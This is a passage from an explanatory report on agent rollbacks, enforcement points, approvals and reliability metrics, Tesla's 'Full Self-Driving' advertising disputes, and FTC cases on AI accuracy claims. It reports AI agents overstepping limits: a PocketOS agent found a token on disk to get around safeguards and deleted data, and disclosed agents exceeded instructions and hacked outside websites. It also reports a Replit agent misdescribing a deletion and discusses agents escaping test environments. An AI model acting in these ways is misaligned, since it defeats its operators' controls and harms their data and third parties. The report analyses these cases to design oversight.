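Rolling back a chat model only requires restoring the earlier model, but rolling back an agent also requires restoring whatever the agent changed. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects it, and that the production database needs a separate procedure. Restoring can also destroy good data. If an agent damages a shop's database at 3 p.m. and the last snapshot, or saved copy of the system's state, is from noon, a rollback removes both the damage and three hours of real orders.

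For compensable actions, the designer pairs each step with another that compensates for it, and the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order if the task fails. In the booking example, a failed refund would trigger a step that reinstates the booking. But if somebody else has rented the car in the meantime, a person has to resolve the conflict.

Delaying an irreversible action can make it reversible for a time. An email held in an outbox for ten minutes can be cancelled during that time, and Railway's change made a deletion reversible for 48 hours. A delay is usually less work than asking for approval, because nobody has to do anything unless there is a mistake.

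Whether an action can be undone also depends on facts the agent may not know. Replit's agent described a reversible deletion as irreversible. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. For more than a day, Crane could not find out from Railway whether the data was recoverable. Operators should therefore classify the agent's actions in advance and test the backups, so that they do not have to rely on its judgement at the time.

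### One request at an enforcement point

PocketOS had given its agent written rules against destructive commands. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the systems the agent calls. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend an independent enforcement point that checks each proposed action before it has any outside effect, and that the agent cannot disable or alter. This is similar to the monitor in a Simplex system, except that it checks requests to banks and databases rather than steering commands.

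In an invented example, the housing association from the first section uses an agent to handle rent queries. A tenant has overpaid, and the agent requests approval to refund £640.

1. The enforcement point establishes identity. The agent presents a short-lived credential that shows which agent it is, which task it is doing and which employee assigned the task. It never holds the bank's credentials, so it cannot leak them or use them elsewhere.
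2. It checks permission. This agent may refund tenants, but only to the account from which the rent came. If another agent passed on the task, the check uses the employee's original authorisation, because a summary may have widened it.
3. It applies limits. Refunds up to £200 go through automatically, those above £1,000 are forbidden, and the daily total may not exceed £3,000. At £640, this one needs a person.
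4. It logs the request and the results of the checks before anything else happens, in a record the agent cannot edit.
5. It asks for approval. A member of staff sees the amount, the payee and the tenant's balance, taken directly from the rent ledger. The approval covers only this request, so it lapses if the agent changes the amount.
6. It executes the payment itself, with a unique reference, and logs the bank's reply. If the tenant's balance has changed since the approval, it stops and asks again.

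If the agent had asked to delete the rent ledger, the request would have failed at the second step, whatever reason the agent gave.

The checks protect the association only if every route to the bank passes through them. The PocketOS agent got around the safer route by finding a token on disk. Checking each action separately can also miss a harmful sequence, such as 15 refunds of £199 to the same tenant, each below the approval limit and together just within the daily limit. Pan and colleagues suggest a second monitor that reviews the whole series of actions. Naveed and colleagues add that monitoring only an agent's final response can miss an unsafe step when the answer is correct.

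### Delay and unread approvals

Approvals slow the agent down. If a five-minute task pauses three times and a person takes 20 minutes to respond each time, the task takes over an hour. A task that pauses at 6 p.m. may wait until morning.

Approvals also take up staff time. At 30 seconds each, approving 1,000 requests a day would take more than eight hours. If one of those requests is harmful, the approver has to notice it among 999 good ones, and someone who has already approved 900 requests that day is unlikely to be reading carefully. If only 20 of the requests are irreversible and only those need approval, the work takes ten minutes, and the approver has to check just 20 requests to find a harmful one that can't be undone.

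Even when approvals are rare, a user can approve a harmful change if its consequence isn't clear. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database to the production database too. Replit warns that if the user has renamed a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in it is dropped. A hurried user could lose live data this way even though the agent cannot change the production database directly. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets users try the app on a migrated copy first, which gives them much better evidence of the effect than a description would.

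An organisation can test whether its approvers read the requests they approve by occasionally inserting one that they should refuse but that would do no harm if approved. If they approve most of these, the approval step mainly adds delay.

### How consistently agents repeat a task

The number of safeguards an agent needs depends partly on whether it does the same task correctly every time, which an average score does not show. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares three measures: pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts; pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

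Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, so its pass^8 is 50%. The second has a 50% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.4%. An employer could give the first agent only the tasks it can do. The second might still be useful for writing code that somebody tests before use, since a failed attempt only wastes time. A high pass@k is not reassuring when actions are irreversible, because a later success does not undo a failed first attempt.

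In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models repeatedly on two benchmarks. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to small changes, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose much less than accuracy did. They left safety violations out of the score because a good average can hide rare catastrophic failures.

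That study dates from February 2026. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), published in October, includes newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and gives agents three attempts at each multi-stage analytical task. On the 18 tasks labelled "B-divert", 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, meaning that they did not complete any task correctly on all three attempts. The best, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on two tasks. At least one of the zeros reflects inability rather than inconsistency, because that agent never succeeded at any of the 18 tasks. On the tasks labelled "C-stop", whenever GPT-6 Astra succeeded at a task once, it succeeded all three times. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on those tasks than on the ones labelled "A-go", while GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent. Three attempts are not many, however. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task succeeds three times in a row only about half the time.

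Estimates of pass^k from a few runs can be too low or too high. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an example agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row are satisfied. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula is right on average over many experiments, but with only ten trials of one task, the estimate jumps from 2.2% for eight successes to 20% for nine and 100% for ten.

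More runs also cannot make up for too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show that, for M randomly chosen tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + v/N) / M.

Here τ² is the variance in success rates between tasks, and v is the average variance of a single run on a given task. Suppose an agent's success rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between tasks. Then τ² is 0.04 and v is 0.12. With 100 tasks and one run per task, the standard error is 4 points. Ten runs per task reduce it to 2.3 points, but more runs on the same tasks cannot bring it below 2 points. After the first few runs per task, a company that wants to know how an agent will do on new tasks should spend its money on more tasks.

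### Twenty steps at 95%

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If a task has 20 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, the steps are independent and every one must succeed, the chance of completing the task is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would need about 99.7% reliability at each step.

The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong. If every step fails in 5% of tasks and no step fails in the rest, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole task. At the other extreme, if exactly one of the 20 steps fails in every task, and each step is equally likely to be the one that fails, each step still succeeds 95% of the time but no task ever succeeds. A 95% success rate per step is therefore compatible with any task success rate from 0% to 95%.

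Agents can also correct some of their own errors. If an agent repairs half of them before they matter, each step is effectively 97.5% reliable, and the chance of completing the task rises to 60%, assuming the steps are independent. An agent can't take back an email it has already sent, so checks are most valuable just before irreversible steps.

A second agent that checks the first can share its faults. Suppose the first agent makes an error in 5% of steps and the checker misses 5% of errors. If the two fail independently, one step in 400 contains an undetected error. If shared faults cause the checker to miss half of the errors, the figure rises to one in 40. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. That evidence comes from running the two agents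 together on tasks with known answers and counting the errors the checker misses.

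## Tesla's Full Self-Driving: a product name as a claim

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software drives the car, and the driver has to catch its mistakes, much like an agent that checks another agent's work. A driver who believes the car can drive itself will probably catch fewer mistakes, so the product's name affects safety as well as whether buyers got what they paid for. Authorities in California and Germany have found the name misleading.

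### What the cars could do at the time of each claim

Engineers sort driving automation into levels defined by the standards body SAE. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 5, the software can drive wherever a person could, with nobody supervising. Tesla sold its customers a Level 2 system throughout the period of these disputes:

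| Date | Claim | What customers' cars could do |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2016 | New cars have the hardware for full self-driving | Keep to a lane and match the speed of traffic; the separate self-driving package did nothing yet |
| May 2021 to July 2022 | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Also change lanes, park and come when summoned, with a test version for city streets for some owners |
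| From 2024 | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Follow a route through most streets and junctions |

In every row of the table, the driver had to pay attention at all times, and Tesla told regulators so. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla says its self-driving technology may be a 'failure' — but not fraud* (2022) describes emails from 2019 and 2020 in which the company and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) discussed the city-streets feature as Level 2. In a later filing with another California regulator, Tesla again called its system Level 2 and argued against restricting such systems in cars that carry paying passengers. The classification benefits Tesla because California requires permits for autonomous vehicles but not for driver assistance.

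### The California case

The California DMV licenses companies to make and sell cars, and can suspend a licence over misleading advertising. Its *Accusation* (2022) lists four statements from Tesla's website, which the agency had checked on five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. Two were the product names. The third was that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The fourth described a car that would look at its owner's calendar, drive to the next appointment and park itself.

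Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer that the current features required active supervision. The DMV replied that a disclaimer contradicting the label is misleading and does not remedy the violation.

Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla said it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval", since the agency had long known about the names and had not objected. Tesla also argued that the state's rules restricted truthful speech. The US Constitution does not protect misleading advertisements, so that defence depends on the central question in the case, whether Tesla's advertising was misleading. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Tesla also argued that "capability" meant the cars could drive themselves after future software updates. Juliet Cox, the administrative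 law judge, refused to dismiss the case.

Judge Cox held the hearing on July 21–25, 2025, and issued a proposed decision on November 20. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the main findings. Cox did not consider "Autopilot" unambiguously false. Tesla had long pointed out that an aircraft with an autopilot still needs a pilot. But Cox found that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention, and placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead. Cox found "Full Self-Driving Capability" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

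Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the second name literally, and that the sentence about trips expressed an intention for the future. These arguments are compatible, since a buyer could know the car did not yet drive itself and still expect that it soon would. However, the website used the present tense and suggested that only legal obstacles remained.

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but refused to order compensation because the case had not established a measurable financial loss. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that the department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to stop misusing "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell. Some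 press reports gave 90 days, which Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) describes as time to appeal or comply.

Tesla complied. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* reports that the company discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. It also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time $8,000 and now offers it only as a $99 monthly subscription. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name. On February 17 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend either licence.

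Four days earlier, Tesla had sued the DMV to overturn the finding. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV presented no evidence that Californian consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without encountering the warnings. Tesla's own evidence weakens the first argument. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that a poll by the company's expert found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Tesla reports 1.1 million customers for Full Self-Driving, so a third would be more than 350,000 people, though some of them presumably learn the system's limits soon after they start driving.

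### What names do to drivers' expectations

Outside surveys support the DMV's position on the name "Autopilot". In 2020, Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, published a survey of about 2,000 American drivers. He gave them the names of Level 2 systems without identifying the manufacturers and asked what would be safe to do while using each one. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any of the other four names. About 6% thought they could safely take a nap, compared with 3% for the others. The word itself may not explain the whole difference, because "Autopilot" was already famous and some respondents had probably read about Teslas driving themselves.

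The same year, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road safety charity, published an experiment in which researchers introduced people to the same driver assistance system under one of two invented names. People who learned about "AutonoDrive" trusted the system more than those who learned about "DriveAssist", and were more willing to do other things while driving. But one introduction emphasised what the system could do and the other its limits, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name.

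The effect of names on how people behave after months with a car is much less certain. In a 2022 Insurance Institute survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name "Super Cruise" does not suggest that the car will drive itself, but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, and that experience probably influenced them more than the name did. A better study would give drivers the same car and instructions, vary only the system's name, and record for several weeks where they look.

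Good performance can also mislead drivers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for approving driver assistance, warns that as drivers come to trust a system that works well, they supervise it less. The regulation therefore requires the car to monitor the driver's hands or eyes, give warnings, and stop if the driver does not respond. It acknowledges that these monitors cannot directly detect a driver who is watching the road but thinking about something else. An accurate product name might help with that driver, but it does little to counter the trust that builds over a year of uneventful trips.

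### Germany's objection and the rules on names

On October 6, 2026, the German transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading because the system does not take over all of the driving. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had offered a new name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", during talks with the minister in September. Tesla now uses that name in Europe. In 2016, an earlier German minister had asked the company to drop the name "Autopilot", according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla must scrap 'misleading' Autopilot name, says German transport minister*.

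In 2026 the ministry had more to offer, because Tesla wanted approval across the European Union and Germany agreed to support it. The two sides also agreed that the version Germany backs can exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, while the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allows up to 50%. The agreement on speed may well improve safety more than the new name does.

California had accepted "(Supervised)" as a sufficient correction eight months earlier, and Tesla still uses the full name in the United States. Germany's position is more convincing because the added word indicates that drivers must watch the road but leaves "full" and "self-driving" in place. Smith's *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* documents broad agreement among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" correctly describes only systems whose users don't need to pay attention.

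The DMV's case relied on older rules against untrue or misleading advertising. California has since passed Senate Bill 1398, in force since January 2023, which bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. They must also give buyers a notice that explains the feature's functions and limits. The advertisements in the DMV's accusation all predate this law.

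UN Regulation 171 is weaker on marketing than on technical requirements. Its introduction states that terms "deemed misleading by national authorities should not be used" to promote driver assistance, whereas its technical requirements use "shall". Each country decides which terms are misleading. The German ministry's statement looks like such a decision, and Tesla had good reason to avoid a dispute over it while seeking approval.

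Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can reserve particular words for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and a business that uses a reserved word to market any other vehicle commits a criminal offence. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely drive itself without their attention. The government aims to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

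A list of reserved words is easy to enforce because nobody has to survey drivers or argue about what a reasonable person would think. But a company can choose a word that isn't on the list. The general offence can apply to unlisted words, but enforcing it can require the kind of argument that took California more than four years to resolve.

### Buyers who want their money back

None of these rulings gives buyers a refund. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 to add an extended version of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving to a Model S. A few months earlier, he had come across a statement by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that new Teslas had the hardware needed for Level 5, and another about how far a Tesla could travel with nobody in the driver's seat. LoSavio and other buyers sued Tesla in a federal court in California, where the company argued that failing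 to reach a long-term goal is not fraud.

The buyers wanted to sue as a class, so that one trial could decide the questions their claims had in common, and in August 2025 Judge Rita Lin largely agreed. Tesla had argued that not every class member had been exposed to its statements, because it had used neither a product label nor traditional mass advertising (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). Lin accepted class-wide exposure to the hardware statement, which appeared on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website, but not to the statement about long trips. The class included only Californians who had opted out of Tesla's arbitration agreement or had paid before it existed.

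The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the decision on October 16, 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. The plaintiffs could not show that every class member had been exposed to the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the lawsuit continues without the classes. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

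If a hypothetical 10,000 people bought the package and 95% of them had read the web page, Tesla's sales records would not show which 500 had not. Testing each buyer's memory would take thousands of small hearings. Few people can afford to fight a company of Tesla's size over $8,000, although Electrek notes that a few have won in small claims courts in Britain and the United States.

A claim based on the product's name should be easier to bring as a class action, since anyone who paid for "Full Self-Driving Capability" had presumably seen those words. Waller's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in June, begins with the names and proposes a nationwide class of people who bought cars with Tesla's older computers and sensors. The complaint's claims are allegations, and a court would still have to decide whether buyers in different states understood the names the same way.

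### Crash victims in court

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Model S with Autopilot engaged was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the Tahoe, and badly injured her companion. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible, so the company owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

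Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the cruise control. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Electrek reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial and settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits in the following months. The plaintiffs used Tesla's marketing to explain why the driver trusted the car. But the verdict concerned a defective design and a failure to warn, so it did not establish that the name was false advertising.

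Another case might have tested the marketing more directly. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck at 70 mph, about 12 minutes after he engaged Autopilot. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "plausibly misleading", which allowed the claim to proceed but did not prove it. Tesla replied that the driver had ignored warnings in the manual and the car. It settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, so no jury will decide what Mendoza Martinez believed about his car or whether the advertising led him to believe it.

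### What "7x safer" compares

Tesla changed the name on its German website but kept a claim that the system is "7x safer" than human drivers. Lambert found that, according to a footnote, the comparison is with the estimated US average. For the safety figures in its filing with the California regulator, Tesla cited two federal sources, a national sample of investigated crashes and an estimate of the miles Americans drive. Neither covers Germany, which has about half as many road deaths per kilometre as the US.

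Even within the United States, the average driver is a poor match for a Tesla owner using this software. Suppose the software has no effect on safety at all. Americans have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, and drive a third of their miles on highways, which gives an average of 1.5. In this invented example, each row adds one more difference to those above it:

| Difference from the average driver | Crashes per million miles | Apparent advantage |
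|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | None |
| 80% of miles are on highways | 0.8 | 1.9 times |
| The cars are newer and crash 40% less | 0.48 | 3.1 times |
| The drivers are more careful and crash 25% less | 0.36 | 4.2 times |
| Only crashes that set off an airbag count, 60% of the total | 0.22 | 6.9 times |

Useless software would appear almost seven times safer in this example. Tesla's figure might not contain these errors in these proportions, and a careful analyst would correct for several of them. Some errors favour the human drivers, because a Tesla can report a collision automatically while national figures omit many crashes that nobody reported to the police. But a reader who sees only "7x safer" cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from the software.

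The wording also has a fault that better data would not fix, because a driver supervises the car and the figure measures the driver and the software together. Suppose the average driver has a serious crash every 700,000 miles, and the software alone would have one every 50,000. If the supervising driver prevents 99 out of 100 of those crashes, one will happen every 5 million miles. Together, the driver and the software are then about seven times safer than the average driver, while the software alone would be 14 times more dangerous. The same advertised figure could therefore describe excellent software or bad software with an alert driver, and only the excellent software would stay safe if the driver believed the claim and stopped watching.

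Incident counts do not resolve this either. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after linking 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, to Full Self-Driving. Some of the cars had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. These incidents are good evidence of a fault worth investigating, but the count, like those in Waymo's recalls, does not give a crash rate.

A fair comparison would use cars of the same model and age, on the same kinds of road in the same weather, with one definition of a crash for both groups. It would also count crashes just after the driver takes over, since the software may have caused the emergency. Tesla's published method does this by counting any crash in which the system was active during the five seconds before it. The Waymo study described earlier adjusted its human figures for the streets where the company's taxis drive. Tesla would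 also have to account for drivers who switch the software off in difficult conditions, since the miles driven with it on are then easier.

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. Tesla could give a free month of the software to randomly chosen owners who don't subscribe, and count every crash in both groups, whether or not the software was on. If owners without it have one serious crash per million miles, each group would need to drive about 50 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% drop in the crash rate. At 1,000 miles a month, that is 50,000 cars in each group for one month.

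## Accuracy and safety claims before consumer protection agencies

California could threaten Tesla's licences because the state decides who may make and sell cars there. Most AI products need no licence, so agencies that police advertising in general usually handle misleading claims about them. The main one in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Its 2025 case against Workado, a small Arizona company, centred on a single accuracy figure.

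### The detector and its 98%

Workado sold tools for writing marketing text. One of them, the AI Content Detector, coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how likely AI was to have written it. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, unlimited use cost $49 a month between September 2023 and August 2024. Workado advertised "98% accuracy", and in places 98.3%, at recognising text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

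The company used a free model that two Norwegian students, Sivesind and Winje, had built for their bachelor's thesis and posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Their thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, describes training it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The model was 98.2% accurate on abstracts it had not seen before.

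The students called their model an academic detector and labelled the result "in-domain". They also tested it on other kinds of text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado did no testing of its own. It applied the figure for research abstracts to marketing copy and listed three AI models whose writing the students had not used in training.

### How the law treats such a claim

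The FTC explained how it identifies deceptive advertising in a 1983 policy statement. The agency first works out what an advertisement would lead a reasonable customer to believe, including by implication. It then asks whether that belief is likely to be wrong and whether the claim is material, meaning likely to affect the customer's decision. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

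A marketer who read Workado's website would have expected the detector to classify about 98 in 100 pieces of marketing copy correctly. The claim was material because accuracy is the main reason to buy a detector.

The FTC can show that a claim was misleading by proving either that it was false or that the company lacked substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must have before making an objective claim. An advertiser who states a number implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. If they don't, the advertisement is deceptive even if the number later turns out to be right.

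How much evidence a company needs depends on factors the FTC listed in a 1972 case against Pfizer, including the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. If the advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, such as a laboratory test, the company must have at least that.

The FTC charged Workado in both ways. The second is especially useful for AI products, because often nobody knows how accurate a system is on the inputs its customers submit. The FTC could rely on the students' published results instead of measuring the detector itself.

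### What "98% accurate" leaves out

The students' figures for abstracts imply that the detector catches 99.7% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 3.3% of human ones. For general text, the error rate on human texts can be calculated if the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% accuracy on AI texts come from the same test, with equal numbers of AI and human texts. The detector would then have classified 95.8% of the human texts correctly, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5, and wrongly flagged the other 4.2%.

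| Essays and detector | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half AI, performing as on abstracts | 997 of 1,000 | 33 of 1,000 | 98% | 97% |
| Half AI, performing as on general text | 532 of 1,000 | 42 of 1,000 | 74.5% | 93% |
| 5% AI, performing as on abstracts | 100 of 100 | 63 of 1,900 | 97% | 61% |
| 5% AI, performing as on general text | 53 of 100 | 80 of 1,900 | 94% | 40% |
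| 5% AI, a detector that never flags anything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 1,900 | 95% | No flags |

The first two rows show the effect of the test set, which was Workado's main problem. But the 98% figure would have been a poor guide even if the school's essays had resembled research abstracts. If only 5% of the essays are AI-written, nearly two in five flagged students wrote their own work.

In the fourth row, the detector is just as weak on general text as in the second, but its accuracy rises from 74.5% to 94% because most of the essays are now by humans, and it usually labels those correctly. Yet 60% of the essays it flags as AI-written are by humans, and a program that never flagged an essay would be slightly more accurate.

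Which kind of error matters more also depends on the customer. A marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will pass as human cares about the 53.2%, and for that purpose the FTC's comparison with a coin toss is fair. A teacher has more reason to worry about the 4.2%. There the comparison makes the detector look worse than it is, since a coin toss would flag half of the honest students' work as AI-written.

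An April 2025 FTC press release misreported 53% as the model's accuracy rate on general-purpose content. In the complaint, 53% is the share of AI-written text the model detected. The law firm Crowell & Moring repeated the mistake in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. The highest accuracy in the complaint is 74.5%, still far enough below 98% to support the charge.

### The terms of the order

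Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commissioners approved the final order 3–0. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, has eight provisions:

| Provision | What it means for Workado |
|---|---|
| Claims | It may make no claim about how well any of its AI detectors works, including image detectors, unless the claim is not misleading and reliable evidence supports it |
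| Evidence | It must keep its test data and protocols, with its reasons for thinking the data suits the expected uses |
| Customer notices | It must email every subscriber about the settlement, within 180 days for existing ones |
| Acknowledgments | It must give the order to its directors, managers and relevant staff, and collect signed receipts |
| Compliance reports | It must report under penalty of perjury after one year, then annually for three more |
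| Records | For ten years it must create records such as accounts, advertisements and any tests or complaints that contradict its claims, and keep each for five years |
| Monitoring | It must answer requests for records within ten days, and FTC staff may pose as customers |
| Duration | The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the government sues over a violation |

The provision on claims requires Workado to have sufficient and timely evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. A detector tested on one year's chat models may miss text from the next year's, so an old result may no longer support the same advertisement. To keep advertising an accuracy figure, the company would have to validate its detector continuously.

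The evidence provision covers much of what a careful reader could learn from the students' model card. Workado must document where its test data came from, how it kept test data separate from training data, and how many errors of each kind it found.

The public will not necessarily see Workado's evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes another provision, which would require Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order does not contain this provision, although the first provision still refers to it by title. Two advocacy groups, EPIC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The agency declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims gave enough protection.

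### Weapons scanners, drive-throughs and a withdrawn order

The FTC's November 2024 case against Evolv Technologies concerned a claim that left out the trade-off between detecting weapons and avoiding false alarms, whereas Workado had advertised a figure from the wrong test. Evolv sold AI-based scanners to schools and advertised that they detected weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to the FTC, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

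Each part of Evolv's claim could be true at some setting, but the school needed both to be true at the same setting. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, which was more relief than Workado's subscribers received. Evolv stressed that the case concerned its past marketing and not whether its scanners were useful.

Investors have separate protection. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, settled with Presto Automation, whose software took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. Presto had told investors that the software eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found that people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. A restaurant might not mind this if the orders were correct, but it mattered to investors because paying people to handle most orders greatly changes a business's costs as it grows.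 Presto paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

The FTC has also withdrawn one of its AI orders. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information, and barred the company from offering that service. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then in the minority on the commission, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside. It said that the complaint did not meet the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

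The withdrawal does little to weaken the Workado case. The FTC had accused Rytr of providing a tool that customers could use to deceive others, not of exaggerating what the tool could do. Holding a company responsible for its customers' potential deception is more contested because the same tool can also help someone write an honest review. Ferguson was chairman when the commission approved the Workado order.

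### The 2026 inquiry into AI developers

Claims about safety are harder to test than claims about accuracy. On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The companies had disclosed cases in which their agents exceeded instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

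On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. They cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

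The marketing materials matter because a security incident alone does not deceive anyone. Suppose a company advertises that it tests new models in a sealed environment, and an agent then escapes. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that the advertisement misled customers about something that mattered to them. Evidence that the company had never checked whether the environment was sealed would help show this.

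The agency can also act against unfair practices without relying on any claim the company made. It then has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh. This approach may suit the hacking incidents better, since the owner of a hacked website has probably never relied on the AI company's advertising.

Broad safety claims are hard to substantiate for the same reason that Cruise's repair was hard to confirm. Even if an agent completed 10,000 independent test tasks without trying to escape, it could still try 300 times a day across a million daily tasks. The company could truthfully advertise the test result, but the test would not support the claim that its agents never try to escape.

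Neither company immediately responded when the Associated Press asked about the inquiry. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Anthropic also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

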